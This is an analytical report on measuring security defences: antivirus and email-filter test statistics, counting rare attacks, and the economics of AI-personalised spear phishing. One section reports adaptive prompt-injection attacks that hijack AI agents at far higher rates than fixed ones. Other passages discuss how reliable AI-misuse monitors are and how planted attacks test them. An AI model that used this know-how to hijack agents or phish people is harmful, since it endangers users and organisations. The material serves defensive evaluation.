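AV-Comparatives tested consumer products against both common and targeted attacks in autumn 2025. For its *Malware Protection Test* (2025), it used telemetry to help choose 9,995 recent and widespread malicious files, and grouped similar variants so that no single program would dominate. The products scanned the files first, and the testers then ran any file that the scans had missed. A product failed if it neither prevented nor reversed the malware's changes to the computer. The testers stopped collecting files at the beginning of August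 and began testing a month later, so vendors had some time to learn about the files.

The targeted test, which ran in September and October, used the 15 hand-built attacks described earlier. Eight brands took part in both tests.

| Product | Common files stopped, of 9,995 | Common files detected by scanning | Targeted attacks stopped, of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESET | 9,995 | 98.3% | 15 |
| Bitdefender | 9,994 | 98.8% | 15 |
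| G Data | 9,995 | 99.1% | 13 |
| Kaspersky | 9,994 | 98.1% | 13 |
| Avast | 9,993 | 98.9% | 13 |
| AVG | 9,993 | 98.9% | 13 |
| Norton | 9,993 | 98.9% | 13 |
| Avira | 9,994 | 98.9% | 12 |

These data don't settle whether scores on common attacks rise or fall with scores on targeted ones. A correlation coefficient measures how closely two scores move together, from −1 (one always falls as the other rises) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (they rise in step). The correlation between files stopped and targeted attacks stopped is weakly positive, at 0.38, but with only eight products the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.44 to 0.86. Using scanning results instead of files stopped gives a correlation of −0.36, partly because ESET had the second-lowest scanning rate and a perfect score against targeted attacks.

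On the common test, the best of the eight brands stopped only two more files than the worst, so a slightly different set of files could easily change their ranking.

The table also counts largely the same product three times, because AVG and Norton are rebranded versions of Avast, according to AV-Comparatives. Counting it once lowers the correlation to 0.33 and widens the interval further. G Data uses Bitdefender's engine, and their results in the common test differed by one file, yet G Data stopped two fewer targeted attacks. The parts each company adds around the engine may matter more against targeted attacks, but a gap of two attacks could also be luck.

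### What a score out of fifteen can show

An exact binomial interval gives the range of true catch rates that fit a test result reasonably well. For a 95% interval, the lower limit is the catch rate at which a product would have only a 2.5% chance of doing this well or better. The upper limit is the rate at which it would have only a 2.5% chance of doing this badly or worse. If a product stops k of n attacks, the lower limit L is the solution of

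Σᵢ₌ₖⁿ C(n, i) × Lⁱ × (1 − L)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.025

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i attacks out of n. For a perfect score this reduces to L¹⁵ = 0.025, so L is about 78%, and the upper limit is 100%.

| Targeted attacks stopped | Catch rate in the test | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 12 of 15 | 80% | 52% to 96% |
| 13 of 15 | 87% | 60% to 98% |
| 15 of 15 | 100% | 78% to 100% |

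Avira's true rate could therefore be higher than ESET's. Overlapping intervals don't prove that two products are equal, and comparing them attack by attack is fairer here because both faced the same 15 attacks. ESET stopped all 15 and Avira missed three, so they differ only on those three. If the products were equally good, each difference would be equally likely to favour either one. All three would then favour the same product one time in four, which is too often to justify a ranking.

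The differences across the whole group are also no larger than luck would produce. Together, the eight brands stopped 107 of 120 attempts, or 89%. If every brand had a true rate of 89% and the results were independent, luck alone would give their scores a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 1.2 attacks. The actual figure is 1.1. The products may really differ, but the test doesn't clearly show it, so there is little for scores on common attacks to predict.

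A tester would need to run roughly 200 attacks on each product to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 80% and 90%, by the usual calculation for two separate samples. Even then, the interval would cover only sampling error. It treats the attacks as a random draw from all the targeted attacks a product might face, but AV-Comparatives chose its 15 to fill a grid. An attacker who uses a method outside the grid could do much better or worse than the interval suggests.

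A demanding test can also fail to separate products because nearly all of them pass. In March and April 2026, AV-TEST tested eight consumer products against ransomware and infostealers, which are programs that steal passwords and other data. Seven made no mistakes. Six of the eight brands were also in the AV-Comparatives comparison. AV-TEST's attacks were not built for one victim, so even more varied scores would not show whether results on common attacks predict results on targeted ones.

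### The products that stayed out

The common test covered 19 products. Eleven are missing from the table because their vendors opted out of the targeted test. K7, Malwarebytes, Panda, Trend Micro and Quick Heal were among those 11. They missed the most files in the common test, between 10 and 52 each, while no brand in the table missed more than two.

Those five would have been the most useful products to include, because poor results from them against targeted attacks would have made a much stronger case that scores on common attacks predict scores on targeted ones. Leaving out the weakest products on one measure usually makes a correlation look smaller than it is across the whole market, just as height seems less important in basketball if one looks only at professional players. But McAfee and Microsoft, which stopped all 9,995 common files, also stayed out of the targeted test, and a poor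 result from either would have weakened the case.

AV-Comparatives says that, in its experience, many consumer antivirus programs don't protect effectively against the kinds of attack in its targeted test, so it gives an award for stopping as few as five of the 15 attacks. All 19 products in the common test stopped at least 99.4% of the files. This suggests that a product can do very well against common malware and badly against targeted attacks, although AV-Comparatives published no scores that would confirm this for the products missing from the targeted test.

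A product may also score high on common malware partly because it blocks files readily. In the common test, Avira wrongly blocked 45 harmless files and McAfee 46, while Kaspersky blocked three. Avira's strictness didn't obviously help it against targeted attacks, where it had the lowest score. None of the eight brands blocked legitimate activity in the separate false-alarm check for the targeted test.

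AV-Comparatives' *APT Detection Coverage 2026* report emphasised the growing importance of analysing a program's behaviour when defending against advanced threats. If that is right, a product that relies on recognising known files could score well on common attacks and still fail against a new one. But in the 2025 targeted test, ESET and Bitdefender detected most of the attacks before they ran, whereas Avira mostly detected them as they ran. Checking a file for suspicious features can evidently work against new attacks too, at least when they resemble older ones.

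### Gmail's 99.9% and SE Labs' 63%

The gap is larger for email. *Gmail's protections are strong and effective* (Google, 2025) says that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of phishing and malware attempts. A year earlier, SE Labs had found that Google Workspace, the business version of Google's email service, detected 305 of 486 attacks, or 63%.

The other two services in that test were a commercial add-on from Trend Micro and mailcow, a free open-source system.

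| Type of attack | Sent | Trend Micro detected | Google detected | mailcow detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 300 | 300 | 267 | 112 |
| Malware | 60 | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Business email compromise | 26 | 26 | 4 | 5 |
| Social engineering | 100 | 100 | 4 | 0 |
| All | 486 | 486 | 305 | 147 |

Google's own figure of 99.9% covers only phishing and malware. In those two categories, Google Workspace detected 297 of 360 emails, or 82.5%, which is a fairer comparison than its overall rate of 63%. More than half of its misses were in social engineering, where many of the messages, such as lottery and money-transfer scams, are really bulk attacks. Without that category, its detection rate rises to 78%.

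The two remaining figures, 82.5% and 99.9%, can both be true because they describe different mail. Suppose that Gmail misses 17.5% of targeted phishing and malware emails and stops everything else. Its overall rate stays at or above 99.9% as long as targeted emails make up no more than 0.57% of all attempts, or about one in 175. At the 100 million phishing emails a day that Google reported blocking in 2019, roughly 570,000 could be targeted and 100,000 of those could get through without the overall rate falling below 99.9%. The true number may be far smaller, but we can't tell from Google's percentage. Google also doesn't explain how it calculated its figure, so it's unclear how it counts attacks that Gmail failed to recognise.

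The same difference helps explain why Microsoft's email service scored low in SE Labs' test in 2018. SE Labs left out ordinary spam, which by some estimates is half of all email. It did include some generic phishing and scams, and expected every service to stop all of them.

Some of the gap may also arise because SE Labs wrote its own emails for the test. A filter can recognise a common lottery scam from earlier copies or from the sender's history, but it lacks that evidence when a single newly written version arrives. This probably explains why Google detected only four of the 100 social engineering emails, since Gmail would be hard to use if 96% of ordinary lottery scams reached the inbox. Real targeted attacks often come in small numbers too, so the test is realistic in that respect, but it may partly measure how Gmail treats unfamiliar senders, whatever they write. Google Workspace also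 quarantined 11 of the 110 legitimate messages that SE Labs had written, a loss rate that a business would surely notice in its normal mail.

The 486 emails are also less informative than 486 independent emails would be, because many were versions of the same scenario. Google and mailcow each detected 30 of the 60 malware emails, and all the malware counts in the detailed results are multiples of ten, so the versions of a scenario probably tended to pass or fail together. If the 60 emails were independent, the exact interval for Google's malware rate would be 37% to 63%. If they were six groups of ten, Google detected three of the six groups, and the interval would be 12% to 88%.

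In these results, the service that did better on one type of attack did not always do better on another. Google detected more than twice as much phishing as mailcow, but only four of the 26 business email compromise messages to mailcow's five. Phishing emails usually contain a link that a filter can check, while a polite request to change a payment may contain only text, so scores on attacks with links may not predict scores on attacks without them. However, Trend Micro's service detected everything, which is consistent with a good product being good against all types of attack, and three services are too few to settle the question. SE Labs said it had also used public attacks that were live on the internet, but it published separate detection results only for the targeted categories.

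### Old and new attacks on AI agents

An AI agent can be tested with a fixed set of known prompt injections or, with more effort, with attacks written for the particular model. In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute reportedly raised the success rate of attempts to hijack an agent from 11% with existing attacks to 81% with new ones written for the model. The result is a serious warning about fixed tests, but it came from a single model, so it doesn't show whether the safer of two models on old attacks would also be safer on new ones.

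Models have become much harder to hijack since then. In Anthropic's coding test of Claude Opus 5, discussed earlier, an adaptive attacker succeeded in fewer than 1% of its attempts but eventually broke about a third of the scenarios. A developer who saw only the model's good score on a fixed set of attacks could reasonably conclude that one hidden instruction in a web page will probably fail, but not that a criminal with a month to spare will fail too.

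Models may well rank in the same order on new attacks as on old ones, since attacks that beat the more robust models in the 2025 competition often worked on weaker ones too. But a model that resists attacks designed for other models may still have a weakness that only an attack tailored to it would expose.

The adaptive tests are also too small to rank models with similar scores. In the same coding test, without added safeguards, the attacker broke 8 of 40 scenarios for Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 13 for Opus 5. The exact 95% confidence intervals are 9% to 36% and 19% to 49%, so the order could easily be wrong.

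### What would settle the question

A useful study would run both kinds of attack against many products, at about the same time and with the same settings. It would need enough targeted attacks to measure each product's catch rate, because luck in a small test hides part of any real relation. If the common scores are precise,

measured correlation ≈ true correlation × √R

where R is the share of the variation in targeted scores that comes from real differences between products, with luck accounting for the rest.

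Suppose products' true catch rates for targeted attacks average 80%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and have a true correlation of 0.8 with scores on common attacks. With 15 targeted attacks per product, luck adds about as much variation as the real differences between products, so R is 0.5 and the study would typically find a correlation of about 0.57. With 100 targeted attacks per product, R is 0.87 and the measured correlation would be about 0.75.

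The number of products matters just as much. If a study of eight products found a correlation of 0.75, the 95% interval would run from about 0.10 to 0.95. With 30 products, it would run from 0.53 to 0.87, which is narrow enough to be useful. Testing 30 products against 100 attacks each would take 3,000 runs, compared with 120 in the AV-Comparatives test. This would be a lot of manual work, but testers would not have to repeat it every year if the relation proved stable.

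The common attacks would also have to be harder. When nearly every product scores above 99.9%, the scores differ too little to predict which products will do better against targeted attacks. Testers could use newer files, so that vendors have less time to learn about them, or record how long each product takes to recognise a new threat. They should also treat products that share an engine as related, and include products whose vendors would rather not take part.

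Even with a strong correlation of 0.8, predictions of the targeted catch rate from the common score would typically be off by about six percentage points in this example. The common score could then help a buyer make a shortlist, but a bank choosing between two products with similar common scores would still need to test them against targeted attacks.

Testers already run studies with roughly the right design. AMTSO's *SE Labs Q2 2026 Endpoint Protection* (2026), a notice from the antivirus industry's testing standards organisation, describes a test in which each product faced the same mixture of targeted and public attacks. It lists 15 vendors, including Microsoft, McAfee, Malwarebytes and Panda, which were missing from the AV-Comparatives targeted test. SE Labs could calculate the correlation between targeted and public scores directly if it had separate scores for each kind of attack and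 enough targeted cases per product.

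## Whether rare attacks can be counted

Testers who build their own targeted attacks know exactly how many they sent. But calculating a defence's catch rate against the real attacks it has faced requires a list of all of them. The most successful attackers often go unnoticed, so their attacks are the most likely to be missing from the list. *Thwarting Sophisticated Enterprise Attacks*, a doctoral thesis (Ho, 2020), describes two obstacles: targeted attacks on organisations are extremely scarce among harmless activity, and many are never labelled as attacks because they remain unknown.

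Uncounted attacks usually make a defence look better than it is. Suppose 100 targeted attacks reach a company, its filter stops 50, and staff later discover five of the 50 that got through. The company knows of 55 attacks and calculates a catch rate of 50 ÷ 55, or 91%, although the true rate is 50%. If staff had discovered only one of the 50, the calculated rate would have been 98%.

An optimist would say that a company can correct for this by finding enough of the unnoticed attacks, or estimating their number well enough, for the real rate to be useful. A pessimist would say that the number of real attacks is unknowable, so a company can only measure its defence against attacks made for testing. Two studies that looked for unnoticed attacks give some support to both views.

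### Spear phishing at one laboratory

Ho, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Credential Spearphishing Attacks in Enterprise Settings*, searched the records of 372,530,595 emails from March 2013 to January 2017 at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a large US research centre. The laboratory knew of fewer than ten spear-phishing attacks among them. The researchers looked only for emails meant to steal passwords through a link, the type used in all recent spear-phishing attacks on the laboratory.

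Fewer than ten examples are far too few to train a program to recognise attacks in the usual way. The researchers instead built a detector that ranks emails by how suspicious they are:

1. It considers only emails with a link that somebody clicked, which were about 2 million of the 372.5 million.
2. It measures how unfamiliar the linked site is to the laboratory's staff and how unusual the sender is.
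3. It gives each email a point for every other email that it matches or exceeds in suspiciousness on every measure.
4. It alerts the security staff to the emails with the most points, with a budget of about ten alerts a day.

The third step keeps the number of alerts low, because an email that is odd in only one respect gets few points. With the same alert budget, three standard methods for finding unusual events found only three or four of the 19 attacks that the researchers eventually identified. To find as many as the new detector, they would have had to raise between 91 and 2,455 alerts a day.

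| Type of attack | Identified | Found by the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Successful, already known to the laboratory | 7 | 6 |
| Successful, previously unknown | 2 | 2 |
| Failed (someone clicked but did not enter a password) | 10 | 9 |
| All | 19 | 17 |

One of the seven known attacks was an exercise by an outside security company, so 18 of the 19 were real.

The detector produced a median of seven alerts a day across 100 randomly chosen days. One analyst could check a month's alerts in under 15 minutes, because more than 98% of them took about two seconds each to dismiss.

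The overall detection rate of 89% (17 of 19 attacks) is less reliable than it looks, because staff found 12 of the attacks by checking 15,521 alerts from earlier versions of the same detector. An attack that those versions did not flag could be counted only if someone noticed it another way. The other seven attacks came from the laboratory's own incident records and are a fairer test. The detector found six of them, which gives an exact 95% confidence interval of 42% to nearly 100%.

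The two previously unknown attacks are stronger evidence, though more about the laboratory's records than about the detector. In both, the attacker had stolen an employee's password without the laboratory finding out. The laboratory had missed two of the eight real attacks now known to have succeeded, despite having full-time security staff and a well-kept incident database. An organisation with fewer staff would presumably miss a larger share.

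### The base rate

The base rate is the attack's share of all traffic. Here it was 18 in 372.5 million emails, or about one in 21 million. This figure is rough because one attack could involve several emails and the detector raised no alerts during the first six months.

With a base rate this low, nearly every alert is false. If b is the base rate, c the catch rate and f the share of harmless emails that the detector flags, then

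share of alerts that are real = bc ÷ [bc + (1 − b)f]

Ho and colleagues point out that a false alarm rate of 0.1% would have produced about 370,000 false alarms. Even if such a detector caught every attack, only about 0.005% of its alerts would be for real attacks. The table shows the effect of three false alarm rates. Earlier spear-phishing detectors had a false alarm rate of 1% at best, and the laboratory's detector had a rate of 0.004%.

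| False alarm rate | False alarms in 372.5 million emails | False alarms per real attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.7 million | 207,000 |
| 0.1% | 370,000 | 21,000 |
| 0.004% | 15,000 | 830 |

A company could have people read a random sample of its email instead of relying on a detector, but a sample of 100,000 emails from the laboratory would have had only about a 0.5% chance of including any of the 18 attacks. For a 50% chance of finding one, staff would have had to read about 14 million emails, which at two seconds each would take roughly 8,000 hours, or four years of work for one person. Finding a single attack would still not be enough to calculate a catch rate. Sampling 100,000 emails only from those with clicked links would have raised the chance to about 59%, but would have missed any attack that worked without a link.

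### What it means to find nothing

An audit that finds no attacks still puts an upper limit on how common they are. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) explains the calculation, often called the rule of three, for surgeons who have never seen a certain complication. If something has not happened in n cases, the upper 95% limit on its probability is about 3/n, for n above 30.

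The rule follows from the chance of seeing nothing. If the event has probability p, the chance that it never happens in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest p that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3/n

If a defence stops all 300 attacks in a test, its true miss rate for attacks of that kind is probably below 1%. By the same rule, if staff had read 100,000 random emails from the laboratory and found no attacks, the upper limit on the attack rate would have been three in 100,000. That would still have allowed for about 11,000 attacks across the laboratory's 372.5 million emails.

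The limit covers only attacks like those in the trials. If a filter stops 300 bulk attacks, the rule gives no limit for attacks written to target one accountant, because the test included none.

The trials must also be independent, but versions of the same scenario, like those in SE Labs' email test, may not be. If the 300 attacks consisted of ten scenarios with 30 versions each, and all versions of a scenario always passed or failed together, the test would amount to ten trials, and the upper limit would rise from 1% to about 26%.

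The people reading the emails in an audit may also fail to recognise an attack. If they recognise only a share r of the attacks they read, the limit becomes 3/(rn), so it doubles if they recognise half. If they can't recognise a certain type of attack at all, finding none sets no limit on how common that type is.

AI companies report similar zeros. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes malicious cyber operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The attackers used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and the company found no such activity on its Fable or Mythos models. A reader can't turn that zero into an upper limit on such activity without knowing how much use the company checked and what share of attacks it would have recognised. The zero may well still be good news, since Anthropic says those models have safeguards that greatly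 reduce their ability to carry out harmful cyber tasks.

That share could be low. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, a forum post about a test of commercial systems for detecting AI misuse, concludes that none of those tested was reliable. The test did not cover the monitoring systems that the leading AI companies use themselves, which may be better.

### Searching old records

An attack that nobody recognised at the time may be recognisable later. *Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2012) used this to study zero-day attacks, which exploit a software flaw before anyone has disclosed it publicly. Antivirus programs often can't recognise such an attack as it happens. But the security company Symantec, where both researchers worked, had kept records of the programs its customers downloaded, whether or not its software flagged them as harmful. The records covered 11 million computers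 and about 300 million different files.

The search worked backwards from flaws that had since become public:

1. The researchers listed the disclosed flaws and the malware known to exploit them.
2. They used Symantec's later antivirus detections to identify the exact files.
3. They searched the old download records for the same files.
4. If anyone had downloaded one of the files before the flaw became public, they counted it as a zero-day attack.

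"Before We Knew It" reports 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure, including 11 that nobody had publicly identified as having been used that early. The attacks lasted between 19 days and 30 months before disclosure, with an average of 312 days. Some may have started earlier than the study's download records show, since those records began only in February 2008.

Most of these attacks were very rare. Before disclosure, 15 of the 18 flaws had affected fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers, and nine of those had affected 12 or fewer. The other three had affected between 20,000 and 1.5 million computers, so even common attacks can go unrecognised.

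After disclosure, the number of attacks using these flaws rose by a factor of between two and 100,000. The researchers counted downloads before disclosure and antivirus detections afterwards, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but the difference in method is unlikely to explain the largest increases. Other criminals probably adopted the attacks once they were public. Targeted attackers could therefore use a flaw for months before it was used in bulk attacks. An antivirus test based on common malware would include the flaw only after the bulk attacks began, when vendors already knew what to look for.

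The method also misses many attacks. It can count an attack only if someone eventually discloses the flaw that was used. The download records covered only programs, which excluded attacks hidden in documents, and the method could not match malware that changed with every copy. Bilge and Dumitras acknowledge that even 11 million computers may be too few to reveal the most narrowly targeted attacks.

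Security researchers have since applied the same idea to AI misuse. For a 2025 conference talk, *LABScon25 Replay*, SentinelOne researchers searched a year of files on VirusTotal, a service where people upload suspicious files for checking. They looked for instructions for a language model or the access keys that programs use to connect to AI services. They found more than 7,000 files with keys, including some previously unknown malware. One program, which they named MalTerminal, may be the earliest known malware to use a language model.

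The results also illustrate the base-rate problem, since most of the 7,000 files were harmless programs whose makers had left a key in them by mistake, according to Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer*. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used MalTerminal in an attack, so it could have been a demonstration or a red-teaming tool. A search of old files can therefore find a malicious program without showing that it had a victim, and someone still has to decide whether to count it.

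### Planting attacks

A company can also plant a known number of test attacks among its real traffic and calculate the share that its staff or software catch. The outside security company's exercise at the Berkeley laboratory was one such attack. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* says that OpenAI and Anthropic similarly use made-up records of harmful behaviour to test the systems that monitor their internal AI agents. It stresses that the results are informative only if the made-up attacks resemble real ones.

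Planted attacks can also help estimate the number of real ones. Suppose a monitor finds 80 of 100 planted attacks and has also found 20 real attacks. If it is equally good at finding both, those 20 are 80% of the total, so there were about 25 real attacks and the monitor missed about five. If real attackers are more careful than the testers and the monitor finds only 20% of their attacks, there were about 100 and it missed about 80. The planted attacks can't show which estimate is closer to the true number.

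Ho and colleagues did not add simulated attacks to their data because they would have had to invent the values on which their detector's success depended. The detector relied on how familiar a sender and a website were to the laboratory's staff, and they did not know how familiar the senders and websites in real attacks would typically be. Planted attacks are more useful for checking whether the people who review alerts are paying attention, or for estimating r in the rule of three, though testers still have to make them about as hard to recognise as real ones.

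### Comparing two lists

A third way to estimate the missing attacks is to compare two incomplete lists. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. For example, they mark and release a catch of fish, then check what share of a second catch is marked. *Nationally Consistent, Locally Incomplete* (2026), a study of missing entries in registers of rooftop solar panels, describes the general principle as inferring an unobserved total from the rate of re-observation.

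Suppose that one list has n₁ attacks, a second has n₂, and m attacks appear on both. If the lists are independent, the share of the first list that also appears on the second, m/n₁, is an estimate of the second list's catch rate. The estimated total is then

N ≈ n₂ ÷ (m/n₁) = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

The zero-day study contains the figures for this calculation, although Bilge and Dumitras did not make it. Their search found 18 flaws, Symantec's analysts had listed 31 for the same years, and seven were on both lists, making 42 different flaws in all. The formula gives an estimated total of 18 × 31 ÷ 7, or about 80, so about 38 would have escaped both. By the same estimate, the search found about 23% of the total and the analysts about 39%.

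These estimates are very uncertain. A standard correction for small samples lowers the total to 75, with a 95% interval of roughly 42 to 108, so the data are compatible with anything from almost no missing flaws to more than 60. The paper also gives 31 as the total on the analysts' list, but its yearly counts add up to 43, and using that figure would raise the estimate to about 111.

The interval also assumes that the two lists are independent, which they probably aren't. Narrowly targeted attacks are hard to find by either method, so both lists are likely to contain the easier cases. The lists then overlap more than independent lists would, which makes the estimated total too low. But the download records could not reveal attacks hidden in documents, which the analysts could find in other ways. That reduces the overlap and makes the estimate too high. The counts alone are not enough to determine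 which error is larger.

The laboratory's email shows how easily the method can underestimate the number of attacks. Its incident records contained seven successful attacks, including the exercise, and the detector found eight, with six on both lists. The formula gives a total of 9.3, which suggests that almost none are missing beyond the nine already identified. But an attack would be on neither list if the victim never noticed the theft and the laboratory's network monitor could not detect the visit to the fake page. There may have been a fair number of such attacks, because the monitor could not detect visits to encrypted pages or anything that staff did outside the laboratory's network.

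Lists can also overlap too little. *A different cup of TI* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) compared two leading companies that sell threat intelligence, including lists of the addresses and files that attackers use. Even for 22 groups that both companies claimed to track, the lists overlapped by only 2.5% to 4.0% on average. This is probably because the companies watch different places and so see different parts of each group's activity. A capture-recapture calculation that ignored this would imply an enormous number of unseen items. Whatever the explanation, a buyer who treats one company's list as complete will miss a great deal.

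AI companies could compare lists of the malicious groups each has found. Suppose one company has identified 40 groups, another has identified 30, and 12 are on both lists. The formula would estimate 100 groups in total, of which the companies had together found 58. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) says that attackers may use different AI models at different stages of an operation, so some groups could appear on both lists. Others may use only one company's models, which would make the estimate too high.

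The companies' published reports would not be suitable for this. Anthropic says its published cases are the most notable and novel it has identified, not typical misuse, so the overlap between such reports would partly reflect what each company thought worth publishing. Anthropic also sometimes shares intelligence with other companies. If one company finds a group only because another tipped it off, the group appears on both lists without independent detection, and the estimated total comes out too low. To make the estimate credible, the companies would have to compare their full lists, record how they first learned of each group, and count a group as overlapping only if both had found it on their own.

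## Whether AI will make targeted attacks common

Past records show how often targeted attacks happened when a person had to prepare each one. If AI can prepare one for a few cents, those records may be a poor guide to how common such attacks will become and how many a test should include.

### Why targeted attacks have been rare

Many people neglect basic security, yet only a small fraction of them seem to suffer for it each year. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Herley (2010) attributes this to how the cost of an attack grows with the number of victims. A bulk attack costs almost the same whether it reaches five million people or ten million. A targeted attack takes effort for each victim, so twice as many victims cost twice as much.

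An attacker who reaches N people earns N × Y × V, where Y is the share who fall for the attack and V is the average gain from each of them. Suppose a targeted attacker (t) and a bulk attacker (b) spend the same amount. The targeted attacker does at least as well only if

(Yₜ ÷ Y_b) × (Vₜ ÷ V_b) ≥ N_b ÷ Nₜ

Slides summarising Herley's paper give the example of a spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and earned $2,800. If the campaign just broke even, an attacker who spent an hour of minimum-wage work on each victim could reach 386 people for the same money, while the spammer reached about 900,000 times as many. Herley cites an experiment in which 72% of people fell for personalised phishing and 16% for the generic kind. Even with that 4.5-fold gain, the targeted attacker would need each victim to be worth about 200,000 times as much as the spammer's.

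Targeted attacks are therefore profitable only where a few people or firms are worth far more to an attacker than the rest, and the attacker can tell which ones they are. Everyone else is mostly safe from targeted attacks, even if they are careless.

Herley and his colleague Dinei Florêncio went further in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), arguing that many attacks can't be made profitable even when plenty of profitable victims exist. Knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally let an attacker into their bank account, but finding the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

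### The break-even point

An attack is profitable on average only if the gain from each success is greater than the cost per target divided by the success rate. At $50 per target and a 5% success rate, a success must yield more than $50 ÷ 0.05, or $1,000. If AI cuts the cost to $0.50 and the success rate stays the same, the threshold falls to $10, an amount that many more people have to lose.

When attacks cost less, attackers also have less need to choose victims well. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley treats this choice as a problem of false alarms, in which the attacker wastes money on people who yield nothing. If a share d of the population would be profitable victims and the attacker needs a share T of attacks to succeed, he must find a visible feature about T ÷ d times as common among profitable victims as among other people. The table applies this ratio to the same two costs,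 assuming one person in 10,000 is a profitable victim.

| | $50 per target | $0.50 per target |
|---|---|---|
| Gain needed per success, if 5% of attacks succeed | $1,000 | $10 |
| Success rate needed, if a success yields $1,000 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 2,000 |
| How many times as common the feature must be among profitable victims | 500 | 5 |

A factor of 500 is very hard to reach. By Herley's figures, a positive mammogram is only about 14 times as common among women with breast cancer as among women without it, even after decades of research. A factor of five is much easier, and a job title or an employer's name might be enough. So cheap attacks weaken Herley's second condition, that value must be visible, as well as the first.

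### Two trials of AI-written spear phishing

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) reports the first well-known trial on people, which is now mainly of historical interest. The researchers recruited 101 people, mostly around universities, and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. They randomly divided the participants into four groups and recorded who clicked on a link.

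| Group | Clicked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary scam email (control) | 12% |
| Email by human experts | 54% |
| Email researched and written by AI | 54% |
| The same, with a person checking and correcting | 56% |

The automated tool cost about four cents per email. When the researchers did the same work by hand for four people, it took 34 minutes per person, or about $19 at the average US wage they used. At four cents each, looking up a million people would cost $40,000, which may make the dog's-name attack practical on a large scale.

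The AI emails clearly beat the control, but their tie with the experts' emails is weaker evidence than it looks. With about 25 people in each group, the exact 95% interval for the fully automated emails runs from about 33% to 73%. The experts also wrote one email for their whole group, while the AI wrote a separate one for each person, so the trial did not compare AI with a person who studies each victim. The journal article *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same results from the same 101 participants, so it is not a replication.

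A much larger test made the missing comparison in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026). The researchers sent emails to 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its security training. Their AI system used open models and the results of a web search for each address. A researcher with the same information wrote 100 emails by hand, spending seven minutes on each.

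| Type of email | Sent | Clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, by a person | 2,166 | 4.1% |
| Generic, by AI | 2,165 | 3.7% |
| Personalised by AI | 3,310 | 10.0% |
| Personalised by hand | 100 | 24.2% |

Czybik and colleagues conclude that AI personalisation, which cost about $0.03 per email, multiplied the click rate by 2.7. The real effect was probably smaller, because everyone who got a personalised email had some public information online, while most of those who got a generic one had none, and people with and without such information may treat email differently. The team also sent generic emails to 600 people who had public information, and about 5.9% of them clicked, on average across the subgroups. The comparable rate for AI-personalised emails was 10.4%, about 1.8 times as high.

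More information did not make the AI's emails more effective. Only 6.3% of the people with the longest profiles clicked, compared with more than 12% of the others. In the survey *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), participants rated the most personalised AI messages only 7.6 points out of 100 more convincing than the least personalised ones. Ratings are weaker evidence than clicks, but both results suggest that a few correct details account for most of a message's effect.

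The researcher writing by hand did more than twice as well as the AI. Both trials used models well behind the current ones, so this gap may have narrowed. If it has not, AI is the better choice for ordinary victims and a person for valuable ones. Seven minutes per email costs about $4 at the US wage above, and writing by hand adds about 14 clicks per 100 emails. The time is therefore well spent only if a click is worth more than about $29, and a click by a bank's finance director may be worth thousands.

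### What happens after the click

Neither trial measured whether clicks led to any money, but Heiding and colleagues estimated how much they would be worth. They assumed that a successful attack yields $136. Lacking better data, they also assumed that clicks lead to money as often as clicks in legitimate marketing lead to sales, with a median of 2.35%, which would make a click worth about $3.20. They put the cost of developing the tool at $16,120. An attacker in a low-wage country would recover that after emailing about 10,200 people, or about 54,000 at the lowest conversion rate they considered, 0.6%.

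They acknowledge that these profit estimates are probably too high, because they leave out the work of turning a click into cash. Herley thinks this work is the bottleneck for attackers. Banks can reverse most transfers, so a thief with stolen passwords needs money mules, people who accept the stolen money and pass it on in a form that nobody can reverse. Each mule can be used only once or twice, and AI does not obviously make mules easier to recruit. If collecting each $136 cost $100 in mules' fees and labour, the break-even point in the middle estimate would rise from 10,200 people to about 51,000.

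The objection is weaker for ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Victims send the money themselves, so the attacker doesn't have to get it out of their bank accounts.

Whether personalising an email is worth even three cents also depends on the value of a click. At $3.20 per click, the extra 4.5 clicks per 100 emails in the German test would bring in about 14 cents per email. But the university had set its spam filter to let the test emails through. If a filter stopped 90% of both kinds of email, personalising would bring in only 1.4 cents per email and still cost three. For the old spam campaign, which earned less than a thousandth of a cent per email, three cents would be far too expensive.

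Some criminals may not want a convincing first email. Herley, in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, points out that a scammer has to spend a lot of time on everyone who replies. An absurd story puts off sceptics, so that only the most gullible write back. This may help explain why about nine in ten opening messages in Microsoft's count of business email compromise were still generic in the second quarter of 2026, although personalising them would have taken very little effort. If AI takes over the conversation as well, the scammer can handle more replies and has less reason to put anyone off.

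### Attackers who don't need to collect money

Herley's argument is about people who attack for profit. A spy doesn't need to sell the file he copies, and may be willing to spend far more to get it than it would sell for.

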